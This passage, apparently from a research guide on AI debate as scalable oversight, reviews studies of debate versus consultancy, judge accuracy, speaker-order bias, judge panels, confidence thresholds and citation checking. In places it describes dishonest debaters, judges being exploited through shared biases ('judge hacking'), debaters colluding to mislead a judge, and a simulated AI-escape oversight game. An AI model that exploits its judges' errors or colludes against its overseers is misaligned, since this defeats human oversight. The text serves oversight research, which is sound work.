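Judges are 64% accurate when the honest debater is rated 100 points above the dishonest one, and 76% accurate when the lead is 200 points. Accuracy stays the same if both ratings rise equally, so it went up because the honest debater's lead grew. The lead probably grew because skilled debaters make better use of the story, which contains more support for the right answer, while the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim against an equally skilled opponent.

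The rules of debate don't guarantee that lead, which could shrink or reverse on questions where the wrong answer is easier to support with quotes or the judge can't follow the refutation. Khan and colleagues caution that their models' training encouraged honesty, so a deceptive model may behave differently.

It is also unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other help the judge, beyond the benefit of hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with two fairer kinds of consultancy. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case for each answer before deciding. Ensembled consultancy combines the judge's separate assessments of the two cases.

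| Format | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both sets of questions. When the consultancy judge read a case for each side instead of just one, that lead nearly disappeared on the easier questions and fell to 3.7 points on the harder ones. Even the remaining lead may not come from debaters replying to each other, because judges were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Much of the benefit seems to come from comparing two cases, which doesn't require any back-and-forth.

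### When the judge can see the same material

When only the debaters can read a text, debate looks useful partly because the judge has no other source of information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also includes questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, some of them on mathematics, logic and science. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was both debater and consultant, and four models of varying ability were the judges.

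Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Having the judge answer alone is a more demanding comparison. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small but statistically significant gain and Gemini Pro 1.0 no clear gain, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse than they did alone.

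The gain shrank because the debaters had less to offer. When the judge can't see the article, even a one-sided speech brings new evidence, and a judge working alone is often close to guessing. When the judge already has the material, a debater can only point out a detail or supply a step of reasoning that the judge missed, while the opponent can still talk the judge out of a right answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the gain may also have shrunk because developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so the models have less practice at judging debates.

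Judges who could read the article also did better than judges who relied on a debate about it. The judge should therefore read the bus-lane file if it is short enough. Debate is more useful when the file is too long, or when the judge can read it but would not notice what is missing.

These results come from models that are more than two years old and were prompted rather than trained to debate. Newer models may be better both at exposing flaws the judge has overlooked and at hiding flaws.

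### Letting the advocate choose

Beating consultancy may also mean little if it is an unfairly weak baseline. An ordinary AI assistant usually gives the answer it has most reason to think is right, rather than defending one chosen at random. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that overseers can let even an untrustworthy system choose its side, provided they train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can.

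Whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses its own makes a large difference to a judge who simply defers. With assigned answers, such a judge is right half the time. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a deferential judge would have scored 88% on them.

There is still a case for assigning answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* presents its consultancy as a worst case, in which a system has learned to sound right to people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, replied to Roger that a judge hearing one side may find almost anything plausible. He said he could argue plausibly both for the square root of 3 being rational and for it being irrational. A judge who heard the two arguments separately might accept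 both, but would have to choose between them in a debate.

Kenton and colleagues found that open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on questions about an article the judge could not see, because the consultant was usually right and the judge usually agreed. But when the advocate had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the error in a debate.

A hypothetical example shows why both results matter. Suppose that in open consultancy a judge accepts 95% of an advocate's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while in open debate the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the advocate is right on 88 questions out of 100, the judge is right on about 86 in consultancy and 83 in debate. But the judge also approves about ten wrong answers in consultancy and only six in debate, which matters if approval is also used as a training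 reward. If the advocate is right on only 60 questions, the judge is also more accurate in debate, with about 73 correct judgments compared with 65 in consultancy. An overseer who doesn't know how often the system is right can't tell which case applies.

### When the debaters are much more capable than the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They had models of different ability play oversight games, including a debate game based on the one by Kenton and colleagues.

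On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, probably because both sides of the debate improved together. In a single debate, the judge's ability therefore mattered more than the debaters'. On one set of reading questions, though, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

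Engels and colleagues used these results to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate. The other three games, which involved hidden roles, secret flaws in code and a simulated AI escape, had rates between 9.4% and 13.5%. All the rates fell for stronger systems.

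Debate did best, but it still failed almost half the time, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard. The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. If two capable systems cooperated to mislead the judge, the main advantage of using two would be lost.

### Speaking first or second

In a three-round sequential debate, the second debater can answer three of the opponent's speeches, while the first can answer only two. The second also has the last word. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held 290 sequential debates for each of six pairings of models, and the second debater won significantly more than half in five of the pairings. Because the questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, the result shows that the only judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred the second speaker, but not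 how often this preference led to a wrong answer.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found the opposite preference on questions with known answers. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side defending the truth spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In 72 debates where no one deliberately tried to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. *When Order Matters* (2026) also describes a first-speaker bias, though among three agents who vote without a judge.

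Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. But a bias towards the first or second speaker can cancel out in the average, because it helps the honest debater in half the debates and hurts it in the other half. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each speaking order, and shouldn't assume they know which position has the advantage.

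### Setting up a debate

Simultaneous turns are a sensible default because neither debater gets an extra reply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses them for this reason, with three turns of up to 100 words per debater. The drawback, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), is that someone has to reconcile conflicting or repetitive contributions. In a debate, the judge has to do this. Both final speeches also go unanswered, so it makes sense to forbid new evidence in the last round.

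Simultaneous turns also allow the judge to see the same debate twice, with the speeches in each round in the opposite order the second time. A verdict that changes should count as undecided. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put the second debater's reply before the speech it answers, so the alternative is to hold a new debate with the other side opening. Kenton and colleagues found that random ordering gave about the same average accuracy as using both orders, with half the compute. Random ordering is enough for comparing formats over many questions, but it won't show whether one important verdict depended on the order.

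The debaters should also swap sides in a second debate. Otherwise, a win for one answer may only mean that the better debater was defending it.

The two debaters need equal length limits, and a comparison of formats needs an equal limit on the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per speech and consultants 300, so three rounds came to at most 900 words in either format. They had found that model judges favoured longer arguments, even when their quality was lower.

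In the debates tested, adding rounds did not make model judges more accurate, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. Two rounds, an opening and a reply from each side, are therefore a reasonable starting point for a model judge. A third round lets each side answer the criticism it has received.

Judges who can end a debate themselves tend to stop too soon. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a third of the mistaken verdicts in debates came after a single round or immediately after the judge had switched sides. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both cases. A judge who has just been persuaded to favor the bus lane by the 12% fall in admissions would then still hear that admissions fell 11% in cities without one.

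## Choosing the judges and deciding which verdicts to trust

Two people can read the same debate and reach opposite verdicts because they started with different beliefs. The choice of judges can therefore matter as much as the debate format.

### What people believed before the debate

Researchers ask judges for an answer before they read anything and again afterwards, to separate the effect of a debate from what the judges already thought. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study led by Maria Victoria Carro, did this with 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological developments, each pair containing one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, without a source text. The team analysed verdicts from 507 people with no expertise in these subjects and more than 75,000 verdicts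 from models.

Participants first chose between two general beliefs, for example that humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unviable. After reading the debate, participants chose again.

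Each debater had to argue in line with the matching general belief, so the one defending the false statement about supersonic flight argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. The argument is consistent but rests on a false premise, because Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. A judge who already doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew has little reason to question that premise. The true statement is also open to dispute, because its defender dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde entered service, when there was hardly an existing market to constrain. Carro's team wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts verify them.

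| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 → 73 |

Debate produced a statistically significant gain. Consultancy produced none, although it raised confidence more.

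The debate group's starting accuracy was low because the researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false general belief and made the false statements plausible. Guessing doesn't explain the group's improvement, although it can raise accuracy that starts below 50%. If all 92 people had tossed a coin after the debate, about 27 would have changed from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. Instead, 19 changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Even so, 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, and with groups this small, chance could also explain the nine-point gap between the two formats' final accuracies.

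Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who began with a true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began with a false one. Neither change was significant on its own after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The judges with a true belief were more accurate before the debate than the others were after it.

A group's average accuracy therefore depends heavily on who is in it. If 80% of the judges had begun with a true belief, and each kind of judge had performed as in the experiment, average accuracy would have gone from about 53% to 65%. An overseer with a real question can't recruit only judges who hold the true belief, because nobody yet knows which belief is true. But the overseer can recruit from both sides and report each side's verdicts separately.

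Carro's team also tested whether a debate affects beliefs beyond the statement debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. For instance, someone persuaded that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to believe that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight rather than a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first statement and 58.4% on the second, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

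### Firmer beliefs about COVID-19

Carro's team deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, on which many people had strong views. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges could question the advocates, which were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

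Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, leaving debate ten percentage points ahead. Each judge took part in several sessions, so the 448 results in each format provide less evidence than verdicts from 448 different people would.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with final accuracy 15.2 points higher than in consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points from their first answers. The groups differed in consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by more than seven points and raised sceptics' by five.

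The consultancy results also show how readily people follow a lone advocate. Judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant correctly disagreed with their first answer, but they also gave up a right answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. The gap between these rates suggests that judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

### Why the studies disagree about model judges

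In both studies, debate helped human judges and consultancy did not. The results for model judges are harder to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human judges, including each person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

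Carro's team got mixed results from models that had received no persona or belief:

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

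Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant.

Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compare the final accuracy of 78.5% with people's accuracy and with accuracy after consultancy, while Carro's team compares each model's final answers with its first ones. A model can do better after a debate than after a consultancy, and better than people do, yet worse than it would have done alone. Some conflict remains, because Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well after consultancy (76.6%) as after debate.

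The model judges in Carro's study also had less to learn from the debaters, who argued without sources about facts the judges had probably seen in training. Rahman's debaters could cite references. GPT-4o, a judge in both studies, was right on 86.4% of Carro's science statements before any debate, but on only 69.8% of Rahman's COVID-19 claims even after a debate. Most people knew little about Carro's topics, so they had more to learn than the models did. This fits the earlier finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate helped model judges most when the debaters had an article the judges could not see.

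The researchers also gave models their beliefs in different ways. In another version of Carro's experiment, the instructions assigned the model a general belief that nearly settled the specific question. When that belief was false, the five GPT, Gemini and Claude models were right 4% to 18% of the time before the debate and 6% to 27% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have judged the arguments weak, or it may have kept playing its assigned role. Rahman's personas probably left more room for judgment, since someone's views on vaccines or the virus's origin don't decide every claim about COVID-19.

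It is unclear why personas raised accuracy in Rahman's study. They don't seem to have made the models judge more like the people the personas were based on. After a debate, models with personas agreed with the corresponding person 66% of the time, compared with 68% for models without personas. If the people and the persona models judged independently, their accuracies alone would make them agree about 61% of the time.

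The order of the arguments explains much of the decline among the smaller models. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, so it chose the first argument about 70% of the time, whichever side that argument supported. Llama did the same. An overseer should test a model judge with the arguments in both orders. The overseer should also use questions with known answers to compare the judge's verdicts after a debate with the answers it gives without one.

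### How much a majority can add

If one judge is unreliable, an overseer can ask several and take a vote. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For judges who are right 57.6% of the time, as people were after a debate in Carro's study, this gives 19.1% + 42.2%, or 61.3%. Two extra judges add less than four points. Five judges would reach 64.0%, and reaching 90% would take about 70.

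Majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. People who began with a false belief were right 44.4% of the time, and the majority verdict of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right only 41.7% of the time.

Independence is also hard to achieve, because judges may share a false belief, fall for the same misleading speech or, if they are models, have learned from similar data. Suppose the three judges, each right 57.6% of the time, always agree on 70% of questions and judge independently on the rest. The majority is then right 0.7 × 57.6% + 0.3 × 61.3% = 58.7% of the time, a gain of about one percentage point over a single judge instead of 3.7.

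For model judges, 70% is not an extreme figure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judges that compare two answers, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 in panels of Qwen3 models. The formula for independent judges predicted the panels' accuracy with a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a formula that allowed for correlation. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict.

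*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 82 of 83 cases where another judging model, Jev, had been confidently wrong, the panel's middle verdict repeated Jev's error. The answer key may have been faulty in some of those cases, which would make the agreement less worrying. But the panels also did not reliably beat their most accurate member on any of the datasets.

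Mixing model families can correct for one judge's unusual standards. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three judges checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for right answers reached by an improper shortcut. Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. A majority vote prevents GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three, from deciding a verdict alone. Voting helps less on problems too hard for all three, where judges tend to miss the shortcut. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found a related weakness in panels that check claims against documents, which became less reliable as the text grew longer and more complex.

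### Voting, discussion and forced agreement

Carro's team tried several ways of combining judges. In a confidence-weighted vote, more confident judges count for more. In a discussion, judges exchange arguments after the debate and then answer again, either individually or, under forced consensus, as a group.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
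| Three people, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Two to four people, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person and two models, discussion | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of one model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three copies of one model, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Three copies of one model, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies of one model, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
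| Three varied models, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven copies of one model, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for votes and forced consensus are the share of group verdicts that were right. For the other discussions, they are the share of individual verdicts that were right, and the row for one person and two models counts only the person's verdicts.

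The two human votes each gained more than 19 points, but most of that came from the debate. The researchers formed 72 groups after the fact from people who had read the same debate in three of the experiments. Across those experiments, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% the researchers measured. Voting therefore added about four points. Weighting by confidence corrected only two more of the 72 groups, too few to show that it works better.

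When people discussed the debate with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who joined a discussion with two models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements, improved slightly, but not significantly.

The single-model panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned some copies a true belief and the others a false one. Half the panels had a true-belief majority and half had a false-belief majority, which is why the averages are near 50%. Three-judge votes mostly matched the majority's initial belief. After the debate, panels with a true-belief majority were right 95.5% of the time, and panels with a false-belief majority were right 12.1% of the time.

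In discussions among three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time. Forced consensus lowered overall accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop. Even when most judges began with the correct answer, it lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%.

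Discussion helped only when the judges were a mix of models, and the gain was significant only with seven judges. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 11% of the time, while those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 28% of the time. With seven copies of one model, the figures were 17% and 9%, so minority judges were more likely to abandon the right answer during discussion than to adopt it.

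The varied panels mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety mattered. The researchers did not test voting with varied panels, which might have done as well as discussion with less computation. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy in any format. For human judges, a simple vote without prior discussion is the best-supported choice. An overseer who wants models to discuss a case should use different models and let each give its own final verdict.

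### Can a jury resist a debater who exploits its errors?

Carro's team also studied panels for a safety reason. Voudouris, Witte and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that juries could limit judge hacking, in which a system wins approval by exploiting a judge's errors. According to Carro's team's summary of the argument, a judge's systematic errors may let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk.

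Suppose a misleading argument fools any one judge 30% of the time. If three judges err independently, it fools a majority 21.6% of the time. If they share the same weakness, it still fools a majority 30% of the time, and adding more judges with that weakness does not lower that rate. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that larger panels would not help judges with shared biases, and Carro's panels of identical models fit that prediction.

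The experiment tested the panels less severely than a determined opponent would, because its debaters defended statements the researchers assigned. A system trying to exploit a jury could look for claims on which most of the jurors make the same mistake. Voudouris and colleagues therefore treat the worst claims a debater could reach as crucial, and average accuracy on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of how well a jury would judge them.

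### Keeping the confident verdicts

A common way to decide which verdicts to trust is to set a confidence threshold, accept the verdicts that meet it and send the rest for further review. When Carro's team applied this to verdicts from people who had read a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

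For 1,000 verdicts, the threshold of 85 would work out as follows:

| | Verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 276 | 207 | 69 |
| Sent for further review | 724 | 406 | 318 |
| Total | 1,000 | 613 | 387 |

The verdicts sent for review were right only 56% of the time, so the overseer loses little by not relying on them. But the 69 errors above the threshold are not reviewed. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, 6.9% of the final verdicts would be wrong, all of them accepting false statements. The overseer should also review a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many errors are getting through.

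The 75% comes from only about 60 verdicts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the low sixties to the mid-eighties. An overseer should choose a threshold using one set of questions with known answers and check it on another, because the threshold that looks best in a small sample may do so partly by chance.

A confidence of 85 also doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right, because Rahman and colleagues found that people were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, especially above 80. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than a constant 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than a constant 50%.

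A confidence threshold that works for one format may fail in another. In Carro's study, consultancy raised people's average confidence by 16 points without improving their accuracy, so more wrong verdicts would have passed a fixed threshold. Discussion among judges also raised confidence without improving accuracy, so the overseer should record confidence right after the debate, before the judges talk to each other.

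Low confidence before a debate is less of a problem. In Rahman's study, judges who began with a confidence of 40 or less were right 76.7% of the time after a debate, where they heard both sides, and 56.4% after a consultancy, where they heard only one. They changed 41% of their correct first answers to wrong ones in consultancy, compared with 12% in debate.

These thresholds apply to people. Carro's team found that the confidence of model judges in panels followed their assigned belief more closely than it followed the truth. The researchers calculated how often a right verdict came with more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. After a debate, the figure was between 83% and 89% for models with a true belief and between 10% and 37% for models with a false belief, whose more confident verdicts were therefore more likely to be wrong. Gemma's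 average confidence stayed above 93 even in tests where its accuracy fell sharply.

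## Checking each claim against the evidence

A judge may be confident without having looked at the evidence. Checking each claim separately makes a gap, such as the missing fume measurements, harder to overlook.

### The procedure

A groundedness check decides whether a given body of evidence supports a given claim. To check a whole argument, a judge can work through five steps:

1. Split the argument into separate claims, including any unstated premises.
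2. Find the source for each claim.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim.
4. Mark the claims that have no source.
5. Set aside the unsupported claims and ask whether the conclusion still follows.

For the bus-lane argument, the first four steps give this result:

| Claim | Evidence in the file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lane opened in March | The opening date | Supported |
| Asthma admissions fell 12% by December | The admissions figures | Supported |
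| Traffic fumes trigger asthma | Medical evidence | Supported |
| The lane cut fumes | None | No source |
| Nothing else would have lowered admissions by about as much (unstated) | None | No source |

Without the last two claims, the judge is left with a new lane, a fall in admissions and a general fact about fumes, which are not enough to conclude that the lane caused admissions to fall. If the only unsupported claim had been that the lane was painted green, the conclusion would still follow.

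Claims are easily lost when an argument is split up. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used a language model to split the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results into separate claims. The model also had to make each claim understandable on its own, so "it cut fumes" would become "the new bus lane cut fumes". Human annotators checked a sample of 100 summaries and found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but also 273 facts that the model had left out.

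A claim left off the list will not be checked. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing legal answers, acknowledges that its human reviewers could not detect missing claims because they saw only the claims the tool had separated. The judge should therefore compare the list with the original argument, taking particular care with unstated premises because no sentence in the argument expresses them.

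For the third step, Xu and colleagues used five labels. A claim was clear if a source supported it directly, vague if the support was less specific, ambiguous if the sources conflicted, incorrect if a source contradicted it, and omitted if no source addressed it. One summary's claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon was labeled incorrect because its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another summary's claim that Coachella tickets were available on AXS was labeled omitted because none of its sources mentioned this. The claim that the lane cut fumes also counts as omitted.

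*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks citations. They require a source for any concrete fact, number, comparison or attribution, but exempt introductory phrases, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations.

### Quotes that software can verify

Software can check quotes for a judge who cannot see the source. In Khan and colleagues' debates, debaters put tags around each quote from the story. A program standardised the text of the quote and the story, then labelled the quote as verified if it exactly matched part of the story and unverified if it did not. It did not check untagged quotes. Kenton and colleagues told their judges not to trust unverified quotes, and to treat anything in ordinary quotation marks as unverified.

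An invented quote therefore can't get the verified label. But the program matches characters without checking what the quote means. If the bus-lane file contained the sentence "No study has tested whether the lane cut fumes," a debater could quote "the lane cut fumes" and the program would verify it. Showing the judge the whole sentence would expose that trick, but it wouldn't expose a quote whose qualification comes a page later.

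A quote can also be accurate and complete without supporting the debater's point. The figure of a 12% fall in admissions would pass any quote check, but it doesn't show what caused the fall. In the earlier debate about an alien ship, the writer who argued for bounty hunters also used a real quote.

Some points are hard to establish with quotes. The debaters' instructions in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) say the questions are difficult to answer from a small quote but easy for someone who understands the full story. Showing that evidence is missing is even harder. No passage in the bus-lane file would show that it lacks air measurements, so an opponent can only challenge the speaker to quote some. Khan and colleagues told debaters to point out when their opponents had provided no direct quotes.

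### Citations that do not support their claims

A citation tells the reader where to look for support, but the support may not be there. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, examined citations in research reports that 14 language models wrote after searching the web. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A model judged relevance and factual support. The results for five of the models were:

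| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A judge who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the page supports the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages hardly changed.

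These figures may overstate the problem. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. They also counted a citation as a failure when the judging model was uncertain.

Xu and colleagues found fewer failures in Google's summaries. About 11% of 98,020 claims lacked consistent support, including 7.0% that no source addressed and 2.7% that a source contradicted. They checked each claim against all the pages that the summary cited and their software could read, so a claim could pass even if its support was on a different page from the one a reader would expect.

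Researchers often summarise such checks with two figures, citation precision and citation recall. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines precision as the proportion of citations that fully or partly support their claims, and recall as the proportion of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose the bus-lane speaker gives one good citation for each of the three supported claims and none for the claim about fumes. Precision is 100%, but recall is 75%. A judge who looked only at precision would reward the speaker for leaving the weakest claim without a citation.

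### Rejecting too much or accepting too much

A checker over-accepts when it calls an unsupported claim supported, which is a false positive, and over-rejects when it calls a supported claim unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for five automated checkers, using 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

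| Checker | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% |

The same work can therefore look better or worse depending on the checker. When Goo and colleagues ran the checkers on identical answers from AI research systems, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the increase came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. When one of three checkers flagged a set of citations, another accepted 60% to 80% of them. The failure rates for Google's summaries and the 14 models' reports came from different checkers, so comparing them doesn't show which system cites more reliably.

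Which error matters more depends on what happens after the check. If a person reviews every rejected claim, rejecting too many claims mainly takes up that person's time. Accepting too many is more dangerous when nobody looks at the accepted claims again.

Goo and colleagues propose a way to limit over-acceptance. Their checker gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support it. They take *n* claims that they know are unsupported, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position *k* as a threshold, where

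*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

*α* is the share of unsupported claims the checker is allowed to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 unsupported claims and an *α* of 10%, *k* is 90, so the checker flags every new claim that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported claims if the new ones resemble those used to set the threshold.

Goo and colleagues first set a threshold for flagging claims using unrelated passages from the same paper, which were easy to recognise as unsupportive. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims, but it caught only 37% when the passages were on topic and did not support the claim. Persuasive arguments probably contain more of these harder cases. Setting the threshold with harder examples restored the catch rate but left more claims to review.

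A simpler cause of some over-rejection is that the checker receives only part of the evidence. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that human annotators checked 50 claims made by a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. The automated checker had rejected 14 claims that both annotators accepted. In all 14 cases, it had received only the beginning of a long passage, and in 13 some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the first 1,500 characters.

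Human labels are also imperfect. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI news reporting had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI judge tended to reject too many claims by the experts' standard, but experts might also disagree with each other about some of those claims.

### Three judges with the same evidence

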